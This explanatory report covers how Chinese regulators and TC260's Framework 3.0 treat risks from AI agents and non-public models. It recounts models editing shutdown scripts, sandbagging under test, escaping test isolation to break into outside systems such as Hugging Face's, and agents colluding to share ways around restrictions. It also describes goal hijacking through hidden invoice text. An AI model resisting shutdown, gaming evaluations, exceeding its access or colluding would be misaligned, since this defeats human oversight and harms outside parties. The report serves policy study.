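# How China understands the risks of capable AI agents, and whether it oversees AI models that are not public

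## Who makes AI policy in China, and what a non-public model is

China has no general AI law and no dedicated AI agency. Several ministries and Party bodies share responsibility for regulating AI, and their rules have taken effect one technology at a time: recommendation algorithms in 2022, deepfakes and generative AI in 2023, and companion chatbots in 2026. *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a Legal 500 guide for lawyers, calls this a "small-incision" approach.

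Most of these rules cover services that the public can use. But AI systems have begun to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and developers use some of their strongest systems internally, out of public view. Chinese officials and scientists have written a good deal about the dangers of such systems, but it is less clear how far Chinese rules apply to the ones that are not public. Evidence from Beijing is incomplete, and official documents vary greatly in how binding they are. For example, one may bind every company that offers a chatbot, while another with a similar title only gives advice.

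### Agents and non-public models

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, using software tools, memory and permissions. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket to Shanghai, while a chatbot can only list the trains. The official Chinese definition is similar. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy document on agents, the Agent Opinions. They defined agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The term they used is *zhinengti*, "intelligent entity", but Chinese writers also use *daili*, "proxy" or "representative". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), a glossary from a Stanford University project, explains that *daili* suggests acting on somebody's behalf, while *zhinengti* emphasizes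 the system's autonomy.

That autonomy also worries the regulator. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official linked agents' independence and wide permissions to leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over behaviour. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. In Huanqiu's *经济热点快评|为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* (2026), a commentator wrote that an agent operates computers directly, so a fault can lead to a mistaken trade or misdirected equipment, which is worse than a wrong answer.

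The most capable agents run on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A non-public model is one that its developer does not offer to the public. The developer may be testing it, usually in a test environment, an isolated computer system meant to keep the model's actions from reaching real systems. The developer may also use it for its own work, such as coding or AI research, which is called internal deployment. Or the developer may have finished the model but held it back because it seems too dangerous or for commercial reasons.

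These situations can overlap. A company can withhold a model from its customers and still run it every day in its own laboratory. Whether a rule applies can depend on whether the company is testing the model or using it internally, since an exemption for research may not cover a system that already does the company's work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes development, when people are still building the tool, from internal deployment, when the tool performs tasks and creates value for the organisation that made it.

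Non-public models matter because a developer may use its strongest system where no user or regulator sees it. Kwon and Casper describe how companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Companies may also let these systems read private code, change experimental code or start training other models. Internal use doesn't bring the user reports, press coverage and outside research that follow a public release, so regulators depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper studied American and European law, but the difficulty they describe would arise in any country because outsiders can't see what happens inside a company. Testing is also risky. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), the official risk framework, cites industry reports of models that escaped isolation during tests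 and broke into real outside systems.

At the end of 2026, Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but they remain some months behind the strongest American models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers have to build around a shortage of computing power. They have probably kept the gap between their internal and public models small by regularly publishing the weights of their leading models. Outsiders cannot measure that gap directly, and a recent move to hold models back could widen it.

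### The bodies that can bind a company

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator and the lead regulator of generative AI. It is both a state body and a Party body, and it signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. According to a history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the science ministry coordinated AI policy from 2017, and CAC took over during the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020. By then recommendation algorithms were selecting the news for hundreds of millions of people, which brought AI under CAC's responsibility for online content.

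CAC's main tool is filing, which requires a provider to register a model or algorithm, with a safety assessment, before starting a public service. CAC also enforces the rules. In April 2026, according to Legal 500, it opened a national campaign against AI applications that had skipped filing or broken other rules, and in June it set up a platform for public complaints.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and regulates parts of it. It and other bodies issued the rules on ethics review of AI that took effect in March 2026. The state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, is an economic ministry, and its involvement usually means that concern for growth influences the drafting. It was the second of seven signatories to the 2023 rules on generative AI, after CAC. The Carnegie Endowment's researchers report that the order of signatories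 affects budgets and careers. The planner also came second on the Agent Opinions, before MIIT.

The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence service. It can investigate espionage and other state-security cases, so a company could hardly ignore it, but Legal 500 does not include it among the AI regulators. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted in 2025 that the minister had publicly addressed AI.

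### The bodies that advise, test and draft

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes AI safety standards and frameworks under CAC's guidance. It cannot fine anyone, but much of the technical detail of Chinese AI policy starts there. Its working group on AI safety met in Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Companies help write standards and frameworks that may later constrain them. The acknowledgements of the 2024 framework include Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

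The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, tests models and drafts industry standards. In March 2025 it reportedly released a standard for software engineering agents, written with more than 20 companies. DigiChina classes such documents as "soft law", which is generally non-binding but helps firms understand what officials expect.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI both work on AI safety, but neither can impose requirements on developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-affiliated research institute, is one of the country's most prolific producers of technical work on AI safety. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, convenes discussions on AI safety and connects Chinese experts with foreign ones.

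The China AI Safety and Development Association is not a regulator, although its name might suggest one. Its history begins at the British summit on AI safety in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how a small group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart, and how several panellists publicly welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Would-be institutes then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The association made its debut in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. China had been outside the international network of such institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*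 (2025) presents the association as an attempt to join international discussions on AI safety.

The founders avoided favouring one institution by joining existing ones in a network, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The people behind it include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned that AI could eliminate humanity, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Fu wrote that the association had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department gave it. They found no sign that the association itself tests models, and no separate staff or budget, whereas the British institute had over 100 employees and £50 million a year. "Safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese one.

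Opinions differ on how long the association will matter. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new world AI organisation, backed by China, will replace the association as the country's main channel for international engagement. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that the association organised that meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, so it was still active then.

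### From law to proposal

The same idea can affect a company very differently depending on whether it appears in a statute, a ministry's rule or a professor's draft. The table lists the kinds of document from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of document | Example | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, added in 2025 | National legislature | Binding, but Article 20 sets no detailed duties for companies |
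| Departmental rule | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, 2023 | CAC and six other agencies | Binding on providers of services to the public |
| Policy opinion | Agent Opinions, May 2026 | CAC, the state planner and MIIT | Sets direction for officials and industry |
| National standard | Basic safety requirements for generative AI services, 2025 | Standardisation authorities; TC260 prepares the text | Binding if mandatory (GB), advisory if recommended (GB/T) |
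| Advisory framework | Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260 | Not binding |
| Expert proposal | Model Artificial Intelligence Law | Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | None |

The advisory documents have more effect in practice than the last column suggests. The basic safety requirements are a recommended standard, but a company must file a model with CAC before launching it, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the standard as part of what the model has to pass. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. Enforcement may be uneven. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, translators at Georgetown University's CSET doubt that officials can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

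The framework is similar. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that it is not compulsory, but that regulators can measure companies against it. It can also lead to firmer rules. TC260 published its first framework in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. By September 2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content was in force. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

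Early drafts are still a poor guide to the final wording. In April 2023 CAC proposed requiring developers to guarantee that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected in public, companies lobbied in private, and CAC softened the rule before issuing it that July. A general AI law is further off. The legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, which would require licences for high-risk AI and create a dedicated regulator, therefore reflects what some influential scholars want but is not legally binding.

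### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, depending on the context. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that this blurs the distinction between the extreme risks that English speakers usually mean by "AI safety" and a much wider set of concerns, from hacking to politically sensitive content. Some translators write "safety/security" when they cannot tell which is meant. On the cover of Framework 3.0, *anquan* is translated as "Safety" in the English title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

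The ambiguity of *anquan* has led to disagreement about whether Chinese scientists and officials share the concern about catastrophic risks. Sheehan sees mounting evidence that they do. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, warns against assuming so. A model can be *anquan* in the political sense and still be unsafe. The 2025 standard covers 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. When the group asked three Chinese chatbots for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two named none. In a set of sample test questions, such cultural work falls under undermining national unity.

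Either reading can be right, depending on the document. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Sheehan noticed that the phrase appeared alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content had a separate section. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public. However, an official explainer published soon afterwards covered jobs and privacy but not runaway AI.

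## The official risk framework of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Framework 3.0 is an advisory catalogue of AI risks and recommended responses. The Chinese text is 48 pages long and is followed by an English translation. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee wrote it with research institutes, companies and specialist bodies, including the China Academy of Cyberspace Research and CAC's own data and technology centre.

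On the same day, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that researchers at Anthropic, an American AI developer, had drawn attention in China by warning that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. The three versions of the framework show how their idea of loss of control has changed.

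### Loss of control in three versions

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024. It divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it. Loss of control came near the end of the list, among the ethical risks, as something that might happen in the future. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, published an English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). It says AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The framework gave no example of a system that had done any of these things. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called it the country's first AI safety governance framework and noted its substantial treatment of frontier risks.

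Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that this version added basic principles for trustworthy AI and a category of derivative risks (wider effects on matters such as employment and ethics). *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) described a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's full life cycle. Preventing loss of control, previously one item in a long list, also became part of one of the framework's governing principles.

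In May 2026, a guest on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* cited version 2.0 and said that Beijing had raised control risks but had not decided what it thought of them.

Version 3.0 keeps the principle and applies it to agents. TC260 now lists loss of control over agents' behaviour among the "prominent risks" and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. Loss of control also appears in all three of the framework's classes of risk, as a fault in a model, as something an agent does during a task, and as a long-term consequence for humanity.

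The 2026 framework cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script or broke out of a test, whereas the 2024 version described a hypothetical self-aware machine that wanted power. Engineers have no agreed test for self-awareness, but they can test for the reported behaviour, which doesn't depend on whether a model is conscious. For example, they can order a model to stop and see whether it edits the shutdown script.

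### Faults in the model itself

The first class, inherent risks, covers technical weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI wrongly, abuse it or use it maliciously, and when an agent malfunctions in operation. Derivative risks are the effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, including, at the extreme, a possible escape from human control. For example, a coding model inventing a function that doesn't exist is an inherent risk, a criminal using the model to write malware is an application risk, and programmers losing their jobs to it is a derivative risk.

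Many of the inherent risks are familiar, such as false answers, biased algorithms and poor training data. TC260 also criticizes the safety mechanisms of both open and closed models. Anyone who downloads an open-source model may be able to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy afterwards. With a closed model, the developer designs the safeguards alone, the rules may be opaque, and outsiders have difficulty auditing them. TC260 makes this criticism of closed-source models in general, but it applies even more strongly to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

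The entry closest to loss of control has the mild title "behaviour deviating from expectations". It describes how a model pursuing a task or goal may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security protections. The model may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box beside this entry describes three kinds of incident, attributed to industry reports, without naming any model or company. In one, a user told a model to shut down a service, and the model changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task. In another, models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or disguised what they had done, to get a more favourable result. In the most serious, models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws or bad settings in the test environment,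 broke through its isolation and intruded into real systems outside.

In all of these accounts the model was finishing a job or improving a result, and nobody had asked it to do harm. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust. The last problem affects much of the rest of the framework, which relies heavily on testing. If a model can recognise a test and hide an ability, a good result may show only that the model behaved well while being observed.

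### Faults in an agent at work

Framework 3.0 has a separate heading for agents. Wen explained the change by saying that in the internet era people moved information and activities from the real world into a virtual one, but now an agent's actions in the virtual world affect the real one.

TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups. Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and pays them.

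The first risks on the list concern identity and permissions. An attacker may steal the agent's login details or impersonate the agent, or the company may have given the agent more access than its job requires. An agent that can pay any sum from any account is more dangerous than one that can only pay approved suppliers up to a fixed limit, even if both run on the same model.

Reasoning and planning can also fail. The agent may misunderstand what the user wants, drift from the intended course or pursue a goal planted by somebody else. If the company tells the invoice agent to clear all overdue bills by Friday, it may also pay disputed ones. An invoice could also contain hidden text telling the agent to send the money elsewhere, which would be "goal hijacking" in the framework's terms.

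The third group concerns the tools and services an agent uses. Attackers can hijack or tamper with them, or feed false data into their replies. The invoice agent may reason correctly and still pay a criminal because the service that looks up bank details returned the wrong account. The group also includes overloaded tools.

Finally, agents keep recent context in memory and may store information for much longer. Either record can become distorted, contaminated or stolen. One false entry, such as a note that a certain supplier needs no approval, could affect payments for months, whereas an ordinary chatbot may lose such false information when the conversation ends. An agent's memory can also contain sensitive data that it no longer needs.

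These risks can combine. A false memory may lead to a bad plan, which broad permissions then let the agent carry out. Changing the model would not fix all of this, because the faults may lie in the company's accounts, tools and stored records. Appendix 2 is therefore a risk management framework only for agents. It takes up nine of the 48 pages, three times as many as the appendix on grading. TC260 has also published a separate report on agents.

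The next heading covers embodied AI, such as robots and vehicles. The drafters describe misleading sensor signals, injuries from faulty decisions and emotional manipulation by humanlike machines. They also expect failures to spread through groups. For instance, one malfunctioning robot in an automated warehouse could disrupt the others through the system that coordinates them.

### Cyberattacks that nobody ordered

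A third heading among the application risks covers AI's effect on cybersecurity. On human attackers, TC260 warns that people with little expertise can now launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. Because AI develops unevenly, the balance of security between the strong and the weak may also shift.

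The framework then describes an attack with no human attacker, in which an agent with a legitimate task oversteps the rules, forms the intention to attack by itself and carries out the attack. According to the framework, a severe case could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to collect sales figures from six databases, and one of them rejects its login. A cautious agent would report the problem. Another might complete the task by finding a flaw in the database's software and using it to break in. A filter that looks for malicious requests would probably not stop this, because the manager's request was harmless. The company would need controls on the agent's actions, such as limits on the systems it can reach and an alarm when it starts probing them.

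A second box explains why this has become more likely. Models have become much better at working with code and planning long tasks, and people give agents access to networks, files and programs. If limits on behaviour, isolation of the test environment and live monitoring are all too weak, strange reasoning can lead directly to real actions. According to the framework, advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, escaped the limits of a test environment and connected to outside networks.

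Breakouts from tests thus fall under two headings, as a fault in the model and as a threat to other people's systems. Both classifications are reasonable. The framework assigns separate responsibilities to model developers, service providers and users. If an agent breaks into a stranger's database, the developer may have trained it badly, and the company running it may have given it too much access.

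### Self-improvement and catastrophic risk

The framework's most far-reaching warning is in its preface, where TC260 says AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build a still better one. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of development will exceed what humans can foresee and control, and calls for attention and vigilance.

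The warning is firmer in Chinese than in some foreign accounts. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), describes a warning that AI "may show" such a trend, but the Chinese verb, *yi xianxian*, means that the trend has already appeared. The uncertainty in the original is about whether people will lose control of it.

Even so, the preface sets no limit on self-improvement and names no point at which a developer should stop. A developer could pass such a point inside its own laboratory without outsiders noticing.

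In its general principles, TC260 calls for active study of shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is a modest commitment, because studying norms does not require anyone to adopt them, and the same passage makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. TC260 also wants tolerance for research and room for mistakes in regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can try new products under supervision. But it calls for timely measures against risks to public interests, national security and the survival and development of humanity.

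Shared norms would need other countries' agreement. The framework recommends working through the World AI Cooperation Organization and other international platforms, and Wen said the major countries need to build mutual trust and learn from each other's practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* devoted its 23 September issue to what the framework showed ahead of a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. It made sense to read the framework with that meeting in mind, because foreign governments can use even a domestic advisory document to learn which risks Beijing is willing to discuss.

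### Grading a coding agent

TC260 wants the strictness of safeguards to match the level of risk. Appendix 1 sets out principles for grading that risk, and the framework names three dimensions: the application scenario (the setting and purpose of use), the level of intelligence (how capable the system is), and the scale of use (how widely people use it). The Chinese text adds *deng* ("and others") after these three, so the list is not exhaustive.

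In the longer version of his interview, published by 华侨网, Wen described the approach as a dynamic balance. He said people should tighten safeguards when they find a high risk during innovation and can relax them when the risk is lower. This approach depends on risk grades that reflect the danger, and non-public models are difficult to grade.

A developer might have two hundred of its engineers write and test software with a highly capable coding agent that it has not released. The agent's level of intelligence would be as high as any system's, but its scale of use would be tiny. The scenario would be fairly sensitive because the agent could read and change private code.

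The table below uses scores from 1 to 5 to show how much the small number of users might matter. It compares the internal agent with the same agent after a public release and with a simple customer service chatbot that has millions of users. The scores and the ways of combining them are illustrative, not an official method.

| System | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Average | Product | Highest score |
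|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding agent, 200 staff | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 15 | 5 |
| Same agent, released to the public | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.3 | 75 | 5 |
| Customer service chatbot | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 | 20 | 5 |

If a regulator averages the scores, the internal coding agent gets the same grade as the chatbot, but if the regulator multiplies them, the agent ranks lower. Releasing the agent would immediately raise its average from 3.0 to 4.3 and the product of its scores fivefold, even though its abilities would be unchanged.

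Using only the highest score avoids this, because the agent gets a 5 before and after release. But the chatbot gets a 5 too, so the rule would put nearly every popular product in the top grade. A regulator could instead set a minimum grade for very capable systems. If every system with an intelligence score of 5 had to receive an overall grade of at least 4, the internal agent would get a 4 and the chatbot would stay at 3.

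Scale is worth considering because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice will usually do more harm if ten million people use it than if a hundred do. But harm depends much less on the number of users in the incidents described in the framework's boxes. A single agent with a route to the internet may be enough to break into an outside system, and the models that escaped did so during tests, so their escapes did not depend on having customers.

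Much also depends on what the regulator counts. If it counted only the 200 engineers, it would miss the 10,000 agents at work if each engineer ran 50 copies at once. It would also miss the millions of people who may use a product containing the agents' code.

Suppose the engineers start using the agent to write the training code for its successor, without any increase in staff. The scenario has changed, because the company is now using AI to develop AI, the activity behind the warning in the preface. But raising the scenario score from 3 to 5 would lift the average only to 3.7, because the score for scale is still low.

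It is also unclear who would do the grading. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the grading scheme in version 2.0 as a rubric for the regulators of individual sectors. The financial regulator would probably grade a bank's agent, and the health authorities a hospital's, but an AI company's private coding tool has no obvious supervisor. If the company grades the tool itself, it has an incentive to emphasise the small number of users.

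### What developers should do before release

Framework 3.0 contains advice for the period before release. Section 5 has separate guidelines for researching and developing models and algorithms, building and deploying applications, operating them, and using them. The research and development guidelines (section 5.1, about two pages) cover the making of a model, which begins before any public service exists.

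In SESEC's English edition, version 1.0 already recommended that developers test the safety of their systems regularly, define the aims and scope of the tests beforehand and write detailed reports. A report on the new version by the state broadcaster CCTV, republished by CNR as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), says companies should build safety requirements into every step of a product's life, from design and development before launch through to launch, operation and retirement.

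Some of the inherent risks also require action before launch. Attackers can poison training data, hijack a training run or steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer may also fail to teach the model its safety rules properly during training. All of these can happen before launch, even to a model that the company never launches.

Internal deployment fits the scheme less well. The coding agent in the example has left development, because engineers rely on it for daily work, but it has not been launched in the usual sense. Still, the headings of the guidelines on deployment, operation and use refer to AI applications in general, not only public services, so a careful company could reasonably apply those guidelines to its own tools too.

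The company would then be the developer, service provider and user at once. TC260 assigns separate responsibilities to each of these roles and adds government regulation, industry self-discipline and public supervision. Public supervision can hardly work here, because the public never sees the tool.

The guidelines are advisory, so they cannot require a developer to tell the government that an unreleased model exists, get permission before its staff use it, or report an alarming test result. Only a law or a binding rule could impose such duties.

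### How an advisory document gains influence

Wen noted that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick. It also gives them a ready description of reasonable precautions. If an agent with excessive permissions caused an accident, the company would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, because TC260 had published a warning. Wen also expects companies that follow the advice to gain their users' trust.

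The framework also suits the way CAC now works. When version 2.0 appeared, Geopolitechs observed that the regulator had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and had kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. A committee can revise an advisory text every September, while a binding rule takes longer to change and may be out of date sooner. But companies can decline to follow an advisory text, and the developers with the most dangerous unreleased models may have the strongest commercial reasons to ignore it.

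Parts of the text already resemble rules. Wen's interviewer said that version 3.0 draws "red lines" by naming prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models. Officials would still need another legal basis to punish a company for crossing one.

They would also need reliable ways to check. In CNR's report, Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, described an assessment system that combines companies' self-evaluations, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, of CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Both men work for bodies that helped to draft the framework.

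## What leaders and ministries said after the AI escapes of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well the models could attack software, so it ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research network and then entered Hugging Face's systems. The models were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack either company.

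The test involved about 1,200 agents, according to ChinaTalk. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from that group. The agents rarely gave up. They left each other messages, shared what they had found and divided up the work, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. The break-in did not improve their scores.

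Most of the activity came from a model that the public could not use. In an update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called it an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already named publicly, played a smaller part. The prototype harmed another company, but a rule that takes effect when a company launches a public service would never have applied to it.

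Outsiders also learned of the danger late. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not understand its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet without permission.

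OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Other models also escaped that year. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview had left a test environment and reached the internet, ChinaTalk recounts. In August, the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

### Xi's speech and the four questions

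China's most prominent statement on loss of control came just before OpenAI's disclosure, so it cannot have been a response to the disclosure. On 17 July, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. MIRI, an American institute that studies the risk of AI escaping human control, includes these passages in its collection of Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

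Chinese diplomats had used similar language before. In a 2023 speech included in MIRI's collection, Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to press the "stop button" at critical moments. But Xi has far more authority than an ambassador. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist at a German research institute, noted that Xi's remark was his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but only when discussing future technologies in general.

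Arcesati also pointed to Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which could mean he was worried about flaws in how models are designed. TC260 had used the same two Chinese terms in its 2025 framework (the second is usually translated as "derivative"), so Xi's wording probably came from the committee. Arcesati was still unsure what Xi meant by control. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theoretical journal had used "human control" in a wider sense that included preserving human judgement and power.

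Framework 3.0 says it answers four "questions of the times", which Xi posed in his Shanghai speech. One of them appears to be "How to get along with thinking machines?", which he asked near the start. Fudan University reports that Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor and one of the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, told state television that the four questions "raised by President Xi" were the ones researchers everywhere needed to work on.

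The Fudan account also gives China's answer, which is that countries should develop AI for people's benefit, make it serve shared prosperity and common security, and build a fair system of global governance. This answer is broad and doesn't cover what a developer should do with a dangerous prototype. Framework 3.0 is much more detailed, but its passage on human control closely follows Xi's list of measures. That makes the framework harder for officials to ignore, although it is advisory.

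### The spy agency and the internet regulator

The Ministry of State Security addressed the OpenAI incident directly on 5 August. CCTV News' *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026) carried the ministry's notice, with a dramatic account of a model that "escaped" from an internal test, chose a target and broke in without human instructions. The account warned that such behaviour would be disastrous if it spread to government, finance or energy. It called closed-source models "black boxes" that users cannot supervise, and pointed out that investigators had turned to a Chinese open model to trace the attack.

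The ministry advised AI users to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin, to keep bank card and identity numbers out of chatbots, and not to give an AI application every permission on their device. It told staff of government bodies and research institutes never to upload secret material. This advice is sensible, but it would not have kept OpenAI's models inside their test environment. CCTV's account named only GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that escaped, although OpenAI had explained a week earlier that an internal prototype was involved. Chinese readers therefore missed the part of the story about non-public models.

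The internet regulator's warning came on 1 September, at a press conference before the annual cybersecurity week. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports them in this order:

1. AI has technical weaknesses that are hard to remove, such as opaque reasoning and biased training data.
2. Leaps in capability have undermined traditional cybersecurity, and "extreme" loss-of-control risks are emerging.
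3. Agents with high privileges can run commands and reach files across networks, and attackers can turn them into spies or use them to break into other systems.
4. People can misuse AI to spread harmful content or cross ethical lines in biology, and AI reduces the demand for some kinds of labour.
5. Certain countries practise "technological hegemony", using export controls and other means.

Under the second heading, Wang said several technology giants had recently reported models getting out of control. During safety evaluations, agents had bypassed their test environments and attacked real outside systems, which she said called for a high degree of vigilance. Her example of a risky agent in the third group was OpenClaw, a popular agent with deep access to a user's computer. Because the escapes happened in tests and OpenClaw is a public product, her list covered dangers both before and after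 release.

In describing the fifth risk, Wang accused unnamed countries of blocking supply chains, spreading their values through training data and producing false test reports to discredit other countries' models. She did not say which reports she meant, and nothing in her remarks connects the accusation to the British institute's result on Kimi K3, which was only weeks old.

Later in September, officials focused on cyberattacks. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major AI risks in an article in CAC's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China. He listed political risk first, writing that AI was directly threatening China's political, institutional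 and ideological security because hostile forces could use it to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk.

Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of CAC, told a cybersecurity forum that AI-driven attacks had become a key variable in national cybersecurity, according to *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (Yu and Lai, 2026).

On 17 September, the Ministry of State Security described another incident involving OpenAI's agents. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reports that, in May and June, agents working on test tasks took over a German programmers' website and posted more than 10,000 messages, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The ministry argued that one agent crossing a line might still be controllable, but that many agents teaching each other to evade detection had already breached a safety boundary. This warning was more precise than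 the ministry's August notice because it identified cooperation between agents as a separate danger.

Xi returned to the subject of human control in Washington later that month, when he met Donald Trump.

### The dispute over slowing down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", in which developers everywhere would limit how fast they built more capable models. He said this would require cooperation with China. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

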